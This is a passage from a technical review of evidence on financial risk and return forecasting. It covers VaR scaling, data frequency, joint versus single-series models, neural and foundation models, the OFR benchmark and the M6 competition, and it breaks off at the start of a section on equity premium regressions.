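$$\text{VaR}_h = \sqrt{h}\;\text{VaR}_1.$$

In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, advised scaling value at risk (VaR) by the square root of the time horizon. A ten-day VaR is then 3.16 times the one-day figure.

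The rule assumes that current volatility will last. Suppose the volatility forecast for tomorrow is 2%, the long-run level is 1% and the variance has a daily persistence of 0.95. Tomorrow's variance is 4, and the expected variance $j$ days ahead is $1 + 3\times 0.95^{\,j-1}$. Over ten days this adds up to

$$10 + 3\times\frac{1-0.95^{10}}{1-0.95} \approx 34.1,$$

which is a volatility of 5.8%. The rule gives $2\sqrt{10} = 6.3\%$, about 8% too high. If tomorrow's volatility were 0.5% instead, the same calculation would give 2.0% and the rule 1.6%, about 21% too low. So the rule overstates risk in turbulent markets and understates it in calm ones.

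It also assumes that ten-day returns have the same shape of distribution as daily ones. Excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails, is zero for a normal distribution and 9.45 for the portfolio's daily returns. If those returns were independent, it would fall to about 0.95 over ten days, but in the data it is 10.63. The skew towards losses also grows, from −0.59 to −1.45. Bad days cluster, so adding up returns over ten days doesn't make the tails thinner. Two weeks wasn't long enough for this portfolio's returns to look more normal, though returns in general may do so over longer intervals.

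Iteration can reproduce some of this clustering. Kole and colleagues simulate 10,000 paths for each forecast, and each day's shock changes the next day's variance. In the GJR model, a path that begins with a fall becomes more volatile, so the ten-day distribution has a long left tail even if the daily shocks are normal. With normal shocks and the whole portfolio treated as one series, losses exceeded the iterated GJR forecasts 1.18% of the time and the scaled forecasts 1.93% of the time.

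Scaling harmed RiskMetrics much less, whose variance forecasts don't return to a long-run level. When the whole portfolio was modelled as one series with empirical shocks, RiskMetrics had a violation rate of 1.18% with scaling and 1.45% with iteration. The scaled version's tick loss (multiplied by 100, like all losses here) was 5.60, about 10% above that of the best of the 255 methods, which is reasonable for such a simple method.

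Whether iteration or scaling does better also depends on how far in the tail the forecast is. With daily data, iteration had the lower loss in 38 of 51 comparisons for the 99% VaR, and six of those 38 differences were significant at the 5% level. For the 95% VaR, scaling had the lower loss in 42 of 51, though only one difference was significant.

### Daily data against weekly and biweekly data

Data frequency mattered most. The table shows results for one model, GJR with changing correlations, fitted to all eight indexes. The daily and weekly forecasts are iterated.

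| Data | Violations: normal | Student's t | Empirical | Tick loss: normal | Student's t | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1.37% | 1.25% | 1.14% | 5.17 | 5.18 | 5.10 |
| Weekly | 1.73% | 1.65% | 1.00% | 6.36 | 6.25 | 6.11 |
| Biweekly | 2.13% | 1.91% | 1.19% | 6.93 | 6.81 | 6.89 |

The loss of 5.10 is the lowest of all 255 methods. Switching to biweekly data raises it by 35%, using RiskMetrics instead raises it by 14%, replacing GJR with GARCH by 5%, and scaling instead of iterating by 2%. Apart from RiskMetrics fitted to several series, every daily method had a lower average loss than the best weekly method.

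The biweekly methods also failed on coverage more often. A test at the 5% level found too many violations for 39 of the 51 biweekly methods, compared with 15 of the 51 iterated daily ones.

The finding that the level of aggregation matters more than the model applies only to the options tested in the experiment. All the models are closely related to GARCH, while a biweekly model has only a tenth as many observations as a daily one. Including very different models could have made the choice of model look more important.

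The best distribution also changed with the frequency. For the 99% VaR, Kole and colleagues found that the choice of distribution had little effect on iterated daily forecasts, but that the empirical distribution was best with weekly data and Student's t with biweekly data. This makes sense because a daily model can generate fat tails through its changing variance, whereas in a weekly or biweekly model more of the tail has to come from the shocks. With 100 biweekly observations, the worst 1% is a single observation, which is too few to estimate the tail empirically.

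This reversal occurred in a GARCH model with changing correlations, fitted to the three asset classes. With iterated daily data, the empirical distribution had the lowest loss, 5.43, against 5.50 for Student's t and 5.54 for the normal. With biweekly data it had the highest, 7.57, against 7.03 and 7.12. Yet its biweekly forecasts had violations of 0.88%, much closer to the correct 1% than the 2.05% and 2.27% of the other two. A method can have about the right number of violations and still perform poorly if its forecasts are too high in some periods and too low in others. All 51 biweekly methods had fewer violations when their VaR forecasts were high, which suggests that they overestimated risk in turbulent periods and underestimated it in calm ones. The pattern was significant at the 10% level for 30 of them.

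### More observations or better information

Daily data could produce better forecasts because they show when shocks happened or because they provide more observations. To separate these explanations, Kole and colleagues doubled the estimation window to about eight years. If too few observations were the main problem, the biweekly models should have improved a lot, but the number that failed the coverage test fell only from 39 to 36. The differences in loss between daily and coarser data grew, but so did their standard errors, so fewer differences were significant. Iterated daily forecasts were significantly better than biweekly ones in 34 comparisons with the shorter window and in 19 with the longer one.

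They conclude that daily models better capture how shocks spread over time. This is plausible and fits the earlier point that a quiet week can hide two large daily moves. But the test is weaker than it looks, because doubling the window doubles the observations at every frequency, so the daily models still had ten times as many as the biweekly ones (2,000 against 200). Matching the number of observations in four years of daily returns would take about 40 years of biweekly data, and the age of the data would then become a problem.

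The 5,021 forecasts also overlap, which reduces the amount of evidence they provide. Forecasts made on neighbouring days share nine of their ten days, so the sample contains only about 500 separate ten-day periods. At a 1% rate, about five of these periods should contain a violation. This is probably why the model confidence set for the 99% VaR was so large. It kept all 102 daily methods, 82 of the 102 weekly ones and even 20 of the 51 biweekly ones.

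The evidence in favor of daily data is stronger for the 95% VaR, which has more violations. The confidence set excluded all 51 biweekly methods and 75 of the 102 weekly ones, but only three daily ones. The number of methods that failed the coverage test also fell between the 99% and 95% levels, from 75 to 11 out of 85 with the normal distribution and from 67 to 38 with Student's t. The normal distribution therefore had better coverage than Student's t for the worst 5% of outcomes, but not for the worst 1%.

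### Modelling the assets or the whole portfolio

A forecaster who wants the VaR of a portfolio can model its assets' returns jointly and then combine them, or model the portfolio's own return as a single series. The joint (multivariate) model uses more information than the single-series (univariate) model, but it has far more parameters to estimate, and so more room for error.

In the 255-method comparison, the joint models performed slightly better. With iterated daily data, modelling all eight indexes gave a lower 99% VaR loss than modelling the whole portfolio in 18 of 21 comparisons, but none of those differences was significant at the 5% level. The other three comparisons all used RiskMetrics.

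This produces another reversal. With normal shocks, RiskMetrics had a lower loss than GARCH when the portfolio was modeled as one series (5.59 against 5.84), but a higher loss than GARCH with constant correlations when it was modeled as eight (6.07 against 5.59). Only the gap with eight series is statistically significant. RiskMetrics probably did worse there because it has to use the same decay rate for government bonds and commodities, a restriction that doesn't matter with only one series.

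Santos, Nogales and Ruiz (2013), in *Comparing Univariate and Multivariate Models to Forecast Portfolio Value-at-Risk*, report a clearer advantage for joint models. They forecast one-day 99% VaR for three equally weighted US portfolios: one of 48 industry portfolios, one of 25 portfolios sorted by company size and book-to-market ratio, and one of 77 large S&P 100 stocks. The test covers 1,000 days from July 2006 to June 2010, including the financial crisis. The table gives the share of violations with the models refitted daily. CAViaR is a univariate model that describes the quantile directly instead of deriving it from a variance.

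| Portfolio | Joint GJR, Student's t | Univariate GJR, normal | Univariate CAViaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 industries | 1.8% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| 25 size and book-to-market | 1.2% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 77 large stocks | 2.4% | 3.2% | 1.7% |

The joint model also had significantly lower tick loss than both univariate models on the first two portfolios, but CAViaR significantly outperformed it on the 77 stocks. A joint model whose correlations respond more strongly to falls had a slightly lower loss than CAViaR on these stocks, but the difference wasn't significant.

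The results for the 77 stocks also depend on how often the models are refitted. Univariate GJR beat the joint GJR model when Santos and colleagues estimated the parameters only once, on data up to July 2006. When they refitted the models daily, the joint model beat univariate GJR at the 10% significance level.

These results also don't clearly favour modelling assets separately, because the winning joint models have Student's t shocks while the univariate GJR model has normal ones. Santos and colleagues justify the normal shocks by noting that the t distributions they fitted to the univariate series were close to normal, all with more than 15 degrees of freedom. (Fewer degrees of freedom mean fatter tails.) The joint models had fewer than seven. At five degrees of freedom, and with the same variance, the 1% cutoff is 2.61 standard deviations below the mean instead of 2.33, so the VaR is about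 12% larger. A larger VaR was bound to help in a sample that contains the financial crisis. With parameters estimated once, the joint GJR model's violation rate on the industry portfolios was 2.2% with t shocks but 3.8% with normal shocks, which is worse than univariate GJR's 3.4%. Much of the joint models' advantage may therefore come from fatter tails rather than from the extra detail about the assets.

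Earlier work looked less favourable to joint models. McAleer and da Veiga (2008), in *Single-index and portfolio models for forecasting value-at-risk thresholds*, found too many violations when they modelled the portfolio return directly, and too few when they used the covariance matrix of the assets. Kole and colleagues cite this as a result in favour of full aggregation, while Santos and colleagues call it mixed. Both readings are possible because coverage tests compare each model's violation rate with its target and don't rank two models that miss in opposite directions. The choice of model also depends on the user. The direct model led to lower capital charges under the Basel rules, so a bank could prefer it despite its excess violations.

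One reason these studies disagree is portfolio size. Santos and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons usually used three or four assets, which give a joint model little extra information to use. Another reason is that some of those comparisons considered only constant correlations. On the 48 industries, with parameters estimated once, a joint GJR model with t shocks had a violation rate of 5.8% with constant correlations and 2.2% with changing ones. Kole and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing correlations hardly mattered. They re-estimated their models every 50 days, so even their "constant" correlations could adjust, and half of their portfolio was in bonds. Either difference could explain the gap, but neither group tested this.

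The ranking of models also depends on how they are scored. Schlegel's (2025) blog post *Comparing Univariate and Multivariate Models for Value at Risk Forecasting* evaluates models on ten large US stocks from 2001 to 2011. Most joint models passed the coverage tests while most univariate ones did not, but a univariate GJR model with skewed, fat-tailed shocks had the lowest average tick loss. Neither type was significantly better overall. Together, these studies suggest that a joint model is worth trying for a large portfolio, particularly with fat-tailed shocks, but they don't support a general rule.

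### Letting the data choose the aggregation

Each method in the 255-method comparison uses only one data frequency, but forecasters can combine several. HAR combines three levels of aggregation by using daily, weekly and monthly averages. Its creator, Fulvio Corsi, chose those levels because investors trade on different time scales. *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions* (Corillon, Smeekes and Wilms, 2026) presents StarTime, a method that selects the levels from the data.

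The idea is easiest to see by writing HAR as a regression on the last 20 days, with a separate coefficient for each day. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the coefficients on yesterday's value, the sum over the last five days and the sum over all 20, the daily coefficients are

$$\beta_1 = a+b+c, \qquad \beta_2=\dots=\beta_5 = b+c, \qquad \beta_6=\dots=\beta_{20} = c.$$

With $a = 0.30$, $b = 0.08$ and $c = 0.01$, yesterday gets a weight of 0.39, each of the four days before it gets 0.09, and each of the fifteen days before those gets 0.01. HAR reduces 20 unknown coefficients to three by assuming that many are equal.

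StarTime estimates which days share a coefficient instead of imposing this pattern. It arranges the 20 days as the leaves of a tree, groups them into four weeks, and joins the weeks into a month. Each of the 25 nodes has a parameter, and a day's coefficient is the sum of the parameters on the path from that day to the top. A penalty pushes these parameters to zero. If all the daily parameters in a week become zero, the days in that week share one coefficient, and the regression effectively uses a weekly sum. A day whose effect differs in the data from the rest of its week keeps its own coefficient. HAR is the special case in which only three of the 25 parameters are nonzero.

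Corillon and colleagues applied this to the log realized variance of Apple's shares from March 2008 to February 2017. StarTime produced a pattern close to HAR's, especially after a second step that reduces the bias from the penalty. The lasso, a common method that penalizes each daily coefficient separately, selected scattered days that are hard to interpret. Neighbouring days carry nearly the same information, so the lasso's choice between them is unstable.

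This is some support for HAR's structure, since StarTime could have selected a different one. But the tree already included the weekly and monthly groups, so the method could only select or reject them, not test whether, say, eight-day groups fit better. A pattern of coefficients similar to HAR's for one stock also doesn't show that HAR forecasts best, or that the same grouping would suit an index or a one-month horizon.

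### Changing the target

There is less evidence on what happens when the forecast target changes. Angelidis, Benos and Degiannakis (2003), in *The Use of GARCH Models in VaR Estimation*, compared many GARCH-type models on the one-day VaR of portfolios that track five stock indexes. The most accurate model was different for every index, though some of this could be chance because many of the models were similar. Fat-tailed distributions, however, generally improved the forecasts, which is a more useful finding for someone choosing a model for an index outside the study.

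Moving from single stocks to an index is a bigger change than moving between indexes. Kilic finds that volatility persists longer in the S&P 500 than in the average stock, which is one reason to expect different models to suit stocks and indexes.

Returns may also behave differently at different levels of aggregation. The economist Paul Samuelson argued that the stock market is "micro efficient" but "macro inefficient", meaning that investors price individual companies relative to each other better than they price the market as a whole. Jung and Shiller tested this claim, known as Samuelson's dictum, in 2005 using dividends. If investors price shares sensibly, a high price relative to dividends should tend to precede faster dividend growth. They found this pattern among individual US companies with records going back to 1926, but not for the market as a whole.

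A simple example shows how both could be true. Suppose a company's price-dividend ratio varies for two reasons: news about its own growth, with a variance of 1, and swings in the mood of all investors, with a variance of 0.1. Mood accounts for 9% of the variance for a single company. In an equally weighted index of 100 such companies, the company news mostly cancels out and its variance falls to 0.01. The variance from mood is still 0.1, which is now 91% of the total. The ratio is therefore mainly a signal about dividends for a company and about mood for the index. A regression that predicts dividend growth from the ratio could work well for companies and fail for the index. If mood eventually returns to normal, a regression that predicts returns could do the opposite.

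The evidence for the dictum is weaker than the argument for it. Companies with unbroken records since 1926 are survivors and may not be typical, and there is only one history of the US market to compare them with.

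## Benchmarks across markets and a live competition

A forecasting result from one market is weak evidence about another, partly because researchers who study shares, bonds and currencies clean their data differently. Jeremiah Bejarano of the Office of Financial Research (OFR), part of the US Treasury, and six coauthors removed this difference in *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* (2026). They prepared data from many markets, following a standard paper for each, and ran the same dozen or so methods on all of it.

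### A dozen methods on 25 datasets

The data cover shares, corporate bonds, Treasuries, currencies, commodities, credit default swaps and options, along with measures of funding stress and bank health. The project page of FTSFR, the benchmark's open repository, lists five datasets of basis spreads, including the gap between Treasury bonds and Treasury futures.

The Office of Financial Research groups the methods into three classical statistical models, two hybrids and six deep learning models, plus the historical average as a benchmark. One of its two scores is out-of-sample R². The other is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which in its usual form divides the average absolute error by the average one-step change in the training data:

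$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}|e_t|}{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{s=2}^{m}|y_s-y_{s-1}|},$$

where $n$ is the number of forecasts and $m$ the number of training observations. A MASE of 0.5 means that the forecasts missed by half as much as the series typically moved in one step. This scaling lets researchers compare errors on series with different units.

The table gives each family's median over all its combinations of method and dataset. "Other series" are mostly indicators of banks and other financial intermediaries.

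| Family | Basis spreads: MASE | R² | Returns: MASE | R² | Other series: MASE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 1.784 | 0.000 | 0.746 | 0.000 | 1.823 | 0.000 |
| Classical | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.832 | −0.038 | 0.818 | 0.030 |
| Hybrid | 0.465 | 0.621 | 0.812 | −0.025 | 0.786 | 0.097 |
| Deep learning | 0.492 | 0.624 | 0.726 | −0.029 | 0.805 | 0.044 |

The newer methods help most on basis spreads, where median R² rises from 0.57 for classical models to 0.62 for both deep learning and hybrids. The OFR attributes this to recurring patterns, such as quarter-end funding pressure, and writes that the newer methods double predictive accuracy, but its figures show a smaller gain over the classical models. Median MASE is 33% lower for hybrids and 29% lower for deep learning, and the rise in R² corresponds to about an eighth less squared error.

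Even the classical family's 0.57 is less impressive than it sounds, because the historical average is a weak benchmark for a series that changes slowly. For example, if the current value of an AR(1) series has a correlation of 0.8 with the value being forecast, using the current value as the forecast gives an R² of $1 - 2(1-0.8) = 0.6$.

On the other series, the hybrids lead on both scores. They also have the best means, with a MASE of 0.81 and an R² of 0.32, against 0.92 and 0.26 for the classical family. The OFR says deep learning has the highest median accuracy here and the classical methods are steadier on average, but its table supports neither statement.

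### Where MASE and R² disagree

No model family beats the historical average at forecasting returns when measured by R². Deep learning beats it on median MASE (0.726 against 0.746), and all three families beat it on mean MASE.

Skewed returns could produce this kind of disagreement. Suppose an investment gains 1% in nine months out of ten and loses 9% in the tenth, so its mean return is zero and its median return is 1%. A forecaster who always predicts 1% has an average absolute error of 1.0, compared with 1.8 for one who always predicts the mean. But the first forecaster's squared errors average 10 and the second's average 9, so the first has an R² of −0.11 despite a much lower MASE. The OFR's figures don't show whether this happened. The medians for the two scores may also come from different datasets.

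Pooling all 25 datasets doesn't produce a clear winner either. The hybrids have the lowest MASE, deep learning has the highest median R² (0.025), and the classical family has the highest mean R² (0.132). The OFR writes that every family beats the historical average overall, but the classical family's median R² is slightly negative.

These results are stronger evidence that no family of methods is best than that no single method is. A family's score averages good and bad methods, so one network could in principle lead on all 25 datasets while its family had an ordinary score. Family averages therefore can't test the premise Bejarano and colleagues start from, that no method is best for every kind of process, as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

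The choice of forecasting method also matters more for some datasets than for others. Bejarano and colleagues plot 12-step forecasts from four methods. The forecasts diverge widely for the gap between Treasury bonds and futures but are nearly identical for banks' cash liquidity.

Researchers can check the OFR's explanation with synthetic data, because they know exactly what structure the data contain. In *FinStressTS*, Sun, Koa and colleagues (2026) found that neural models often need more data than simple baselines to reach the same accuracy. The neural models' larger gains came mainly when the data had hidden regimes or complicated distributions. That fits the contrast between basis spreads and returns, although a simulated market contains only the kinds of structure its designers thought of.

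### A model that led 18 of 24 comparisons

The best evidence for a single leading model comes from *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (Saidd, 2026). Saidd compared nine neural networks on hourly data for four cryptocurrencies, four currency pairs and four share indexes. Each network used recent prices and trading volume to forecast the closing price for each of the next 4 or 24 hours.

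The comparison was unusually fair because every network had the same tuning budget of five trials for each asset class and horizon. Saidd then fixed the settings and trained each network three times per asset and horizon, with different random seeds. This required 270 tuning runs and 648 final runs, or 918 in total.

ModernTCN, a convolutional network that slides the same set of weights along the series, had the lowest RMSE in 18 of the 24 combinations of asset and horizon, with an average rank of 1.3. PatchTST, a Transformer that splits the series into short segments, came second with an average rank of 2.0. Across all 24 combinations, 33 of the 36 pairwise differences between networks were statistically significant.

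The rankings were also similar across horizons. For each asset, the correlation between the 4-hour and 24-hour rankings was at least 0.68, and for the euro-dollar rate the rankings were identical. If all forecasting problems resembled these, always using ModernTCN would sacrifice very little accuracy.

ModernTCN still doesn't dominate in the strict sense. It led in 15 of the 16 comparisons on currencies and indexes, but in only three of the eight on cryptocurrencies. Saidd credits it with all 16, but PatchTST had the lower error for the pound-dollar rate at 4 hours. The leader changed with the horizon for three of the 12 assets, though for Bitcoin the gap at 4 hours was 0.08%. N-HiTS, a network that forecasts at several time scales, also rose from sixth place to third on the Dow Jones index as the horizon grew.

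Saidd also calculates that the choice of network accounts for 99.9% of the variation in error, mostly because the LSTM's errors were enormous on some assets. After Saidd put the errors for each asset and horizon on a common scale, the share fell to 48%, and almost all the rest depended on how well a network suited a particular asset and horizon. Without the LSTM, the choice of network accounted for 68% and its fit to the asset and horizon for 32%.

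The LSTM's failures also suggest that the networks' results depended partly on how they handled price levels. At 4 hours, the LSTM's error was 18% above ModernTCN's for the euro-dollar rate but 11 times as large for the Dow Jones. Saidd scaled all prices by their mean and spread in the training period, so an index that kept rising would move outside the range on which the LSTM had trained. ModernTCN and PatchTST avoid this problem by rescaling each input window separately. Some of their lead may therefore come from this rescaling rather than from convolutions or attention.

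### The missing random walk

Saidd didn't include a random walk among the nine models. This is a serious gap, because a ranking of nine networks doesn't show whether any of them beats a forecast of no change. *Forecasting* recommends testing new methods against a larger number of suitable benchmarks.

The published errors allow a rough check. If hourly price changes are uncorrelated and have variance $\sigma^2$, a no-change forecast has an expected squared error of $k\sigma^2$ at $k$ hours. Saidd's RMSE covers every hour up to the horizon, so the average squared error is

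$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{k=1}^{h}k\sigma^2 = \frac{h+1}{2}\,\sigma^2.$$

This is $2.5\sigma^2$ for 4 hours and $12.5\sigma^2$ for 24 hours. The RMSE of a no-change forecast should therefore grow by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, an increase of 124%. ModernTCN's RMSE grew by 121% for Bitcoin and the euro-dollar rate and by 122% for the Dow Jones.

The match is what we would expect if ModernTCN, the best network, had learned to forecast something very close to the latest price. It doesn't prove that ModernTCN was no better than a random walk, because a model that reduced the random walk's error by the same percentage at both horizons would show the same growth.

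Directional accuracy supports the same conclusion. Despite their low RMSE, the forecasts got the direction of hourly changes right only 50.08% of the time across all networks, asset classes and horizons. The highest of the 54 averages was 50.92%. Saidd notes that this could mean that the direction is unpredictable, or that networks trained on squared error make forecasts too close to the average for their sign to be useful.

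*Leakage-Controlled Horizon-Specific Model Selection for Daily Equity Forecasting* (Nuñez Perez, Aguilar Mosqueda and colleagues, 2026) compared XGBoost, an LSTM and a convolutional network with a forecast of zero return on ArcelorMittal, Dell and the S&P 500. All the models fitted prices well one day ahead, mostly because prices change little from one day to the next. For returns, R² was close to zero or negative, and Diebold-Mariano tests gave no consistent evidence that any model beat the naive forecasts. The model with the lowest price error varied by asset and horizon.

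A model can fit prices closely without predicting returns. Suppose a share's price has a standard deviation of $20 over the test period, and its daily changes have a standard deviation of $1. Using yesterday's price as the forecast then gives an R² of $1 - 1/400 = 0.9975$, but provides no information about tomorrow's return.

Saidd's results also come from a single split of the data, with the last 15% as the test set. For cryptocurrencies, which trade around the clock, that is about six months. Saidd acknowledges that the study can't show whether the ranking would hold in a different market regime. The 24 comparisons also aren't independent, since cryptocurrencies tend to move together, as do share indexes. So the evidence for ModernTCN is strong for hourly price forecasts by neural networks in one recent period, but weak beyond that.

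### The same architectures scored by portfolio returns

A different task can turn Saidd's ranking nearly upside down. Saly-Kaufmann, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?*, compared 16 models on daily data for futures on commodities, energy, bonds, currencies and share indexes. Each model produces a position between −1 (fully short, a bet on a fall) and 1 (fully long), which the researchers scale down for volatile assets. They then score the whole portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. For daily returns $r_t$, the annual figure is

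$$\text{Sharpe} = \sqrt{252}\;\frac{\bar r}{s_r},$$

where 252 is the approximate number of trading days in a year. The models train directly on this ratio instead of on squared error. The table shows some of the results before trading costs.

| Model | 2010–2024 | 2010–2014 | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSTM (LSTM with input selection) | 2.40 | 2.70 | 2.61 | 1.88 |
| LPatchTST (LSTM followed by PatchTST) | 2.29 | 2.37 | 2.05 | 2.30 |
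| LSTM | 1.48 | 1.78 | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| First-order autoregression | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 1.35 |
| PatchTST | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 1.07 |
| iTransformer | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

PatchTST came second of nine models in Saidd's comparison and the LSTM came last, but here the LSTM had twice PatchTST's Sharpe ratio, and PatchTST did slightly worse than a simple autoregression. The two studies differ in their targets, inputs, data frequency, training objective and score, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. But Saidd's ranking would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for futures trading.

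The leader also changed over time, with VLSTM ahead until 2019 and LPatchTST from 2020, but this could easily be chance. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ years of data, or about 0.45 for five years, and the gap between the two models in the last period was 0.42. Paired tests on daily returns also distinguished the leading models from the weak ones much more clearly than from each other.

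The autoregression's swings in performance are harder to dismiss. From 2015 to 2019 it earned almost nothing, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.06 against the LSTM's 1.60, but from 2020 to 2024 it did better than the LSTM, with a ratio of 1.35 against 1.07.

Trading costs didn't change the order of the leading models. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues subtracted costs of up to 5 basis points per trade (a basis point is 0.01%), and VLSTM still had the highest profit. They put typical costs for these futures at about 1 basis point. The related xLSTM model traded only half as much as VLSTM, which would be a bigger advantage in markets with higher trading costs. VLSTM therefore led overall and under every cost assumption tested, though not in every period.

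### Foundation models on daily returns

Pretrained models could in principle avoid having to choose a model for each market. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested this on daily returns in excess of the risk-free rate, using 34 years of data from 94 countries and regions. They evaluated foundation models zero-shot (with no further training), after fine-tuning on financial data, and with the same design trained from scratch on financial data alone.

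They judged each model by its R² and by the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio that buys the shares with the highest forecasts and sells short those with the lowest. The results below are for the US. CatBoost, a tree ensemble, was the main benchmark.

With 512 days of past returns as input, CatBoost had an R² of −0.03%, so it was slightly worse than its statistical benchmark, but its portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 6.39 before costs. The large zero-shot version of Chronos, a foundation model from Amazon, had an R² of −1.37% and a Sharpe ratio of 2.92. With only five days of input, its R² was −46.86%.

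A model with a terrible R² can still produce a profitable portfolio if it ranks the shares correctly. Suppose one share returns 1% and another −1%, and the model forecasts 5% and 3%. Both forecasts are 4 points too high, so the squared errors add up to 32, compared with 2 for a forecast of zero, and R² is −15. But buying the first share and selling the second makes money.

Fine-tuning improved Chronos's R² on short inputs but not its Sharpe ratio. With five days of input, R² rose from −46.86% to −17.02%, while the fine-tuned version's best Sharpe ratio at any input length was 0.07. A researcher who looked only at squared error would have missed that the forecasts were nearly useless for ranking shares.

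Training from scratch on financial data worked much better. A small version of Chronos trained this way reached a Sharpe ratio of 5.42 with 512 days of input. TimesFM, a foundation model design from Google, led with 7.62, ahead of CatBoost's 6.39, when its training data included global returns and company characteristics. However, Rahimikia and colleagues found that foundation models had no consistent advantage over strong benchmarks across scores and settings.

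These Sharpe ratios shouldn't be taken at face value, because the portfolios trade every day and trading costs reduce their returns. Some portfolios remained profitable at costs of 20 basis points, but every portfolio in the cost comparison lost money at 40. The differences between models are a better measure of how well they rank shares than of what an investor would have earned.

Results from smaller studies are also mixed. Marconi (2025), in *Time Series Foundation Models for Multivariate Financial Time Series Forecasting*, tested two foundation models on three tasks, including forecasting changes in the ten-year Treasury yield and the volatility of the euro-dollar rate. Specialized models matched or beat the pretrained model on two of the three tasks. Similarly, most foundation models did worse than Log-HAR in Brini's volatility tests.

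Leakage could make even these results too favourable to pretrained models. In *Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) found that test data sometimes overlap with training data because researchers reuse the same datasets for many purposes. Rahimikia and colleagues avoid this in the models they train from scratch by retraining them each year on earlier data only, but they can't do this for models that other organizations have already trained.

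### The M6 competition

In a live competition, nobody can train a model on the test data, because those data don't exist yet. The M6 competition, which ran from 2022 to 2023, was the sixth in a series started by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. It covered 50 shares from the S&P 500 and 50 international exchange-traded funds, according to the University of Nicosia's *M6 competition* page. Teams submitted forecasts and portfolios before each of 12 four-week periods, and 163 teams took part for the whole year.

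For the forecasting part, teams gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in the lowest fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on. The score was the ranked probability score. If $F_j$ is the forecast probability that the asset lands in group $j$ or lower, and $O_j$ is 1 if it does and 0 if not, then for one asset

$$\text{RPS} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}(F_j-O_j)^2.$$

A perfect forecast scores zero. The benchmark, which gave each fifth a probability of 20%, scores 0.16 on average. The score accounts for the order of the fifths, so a forecaster who is sure an asset will land in the top fifth is penalized less if it lands in the second-highest than if it lands in the lowest.

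For the investment part, teams could hold long or short positions in any of the assets. Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, gives the scoring rule:

$$\text{IR} = \frac{\sum_t r_t}{s_r},$$

where $r_t$ is the portfolio's daily log return and $s_r$ its standard deviation. The competition called this the information ratio. Since it uses the sum of returns instead of the average, the values look large. The competition lasted about 240 trading days, so dividing by $\sqrt{240}\approx 15.5$ turns a score for the whole year into an ordinary annual Sharpe ratio.

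The average team did worse than a benchmark that held equal amounts of all 100 assets. *Single-stage portfolio optimization with automated machine learning for M6* (2025) reports a mean information ratio of −3.421 for the teams and 0.453 for the benchmark, equivalent to annual Sharpe ratios of about −0.22 and 0.03. It reports 5.045 for its own method, equivalent to a Sharpe ratio of about 0.33, but that result comes from a test on the competition's data rather than a live entry.

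Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2025), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, conclude that teams had great difficulty forecasting relative returns and consistently outperforming the market. They also found only a limited connection between teams' forecasts and their investment decisions, so a team's forecasting rank was a poor guide to how useful its forecasts were to an investor. The limited connection is unsurprising because a portfolio's Sharpe ratio also depends on the size of the returns and on how the positions move together. The probabilities for each fifth contain neither, so two teams with identical forecasts could hold very different portfolios.

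M6 is useful as a test of how much skill anyone can demonstrate in advance. It doesn't directly compare models the way the OFR or Saidd does, because teams could choose any method, use their own judgment and change their approach during the year.

### Luck and tactics in M6

The best teams had very high scores, but with 163 teams, some were bound to score that well by chance. Even if no team had any skill and all held independent portfolios, the expected best Sharpe ratio after one year would be about 2.7.

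Staněk tested whether the teams could all have had the same expected Sharpe ratio. In simulations with 163 equally skilled teams and one year of data, the standard version of the test rejected equality every time. Staněk therefore recalculated the critical values by randomly flipping the signs of the teams' portfolios, which gives every simulated team an expected Sharpe ratio of zero. With this correction, the test had close to the right error rate, and the p-value for the real teams was 0.926, which is compatible with equal skill.

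A simulation with random portfolios supports the same conclusion. Staněk had each of 163 imaginary teams pick 38 assets to buy and 33 to sell short at random, then applied the actual returns. The information ratio needed to reach the top 1% averaged 29.8 among the random portfolios, compared with 26.2 among the real teams. The real teams' scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 9.4 against 13.2.

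The teams may still have differed in skill, because a single year provides little power to detect differences. The organizers warned in *Announcing the M6 forecasting competition* (International Institute of Forecasters, 2022) that a year was too short to account properly for the fat tails of returns. Even a team with an excellent true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 had about a 16% chance of finishing the year below zero.

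The prizes also gave teams a reason not to maximize their expected Sharpe ratio. Only the top ranks won money, so a trailing team gained little from holding the same assets as the leaders. Staněk's simulations show that a team with no ability to predict returns could substantially improve its chance of a top rank by adjusting its share of short positions to the current standings. The submitted portfolios are consistent with such tactics. Live evaluation removes hindsight, but incentives like these can make the results harder to interpret.

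A longer contest would help only slowly. Distinguishing a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 from zero by two standard errors takes about 16 years of returns, and few forecasting models stay in use unchanged for that long.

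## Long historical records and splits by market regime

Historical records cover many more years than a live competition can. Some of the longest are for the US equity premium, the return on the stock market minus the short-term interest rate. *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Welch and Goyal, 2007) tested variables that other researchers had proposed as predictors, using annual data that start as early as 1871 and end in 2005.

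### A century of equity premium forecasts

Most of the models are regressions with one predictor:

$$r_t = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

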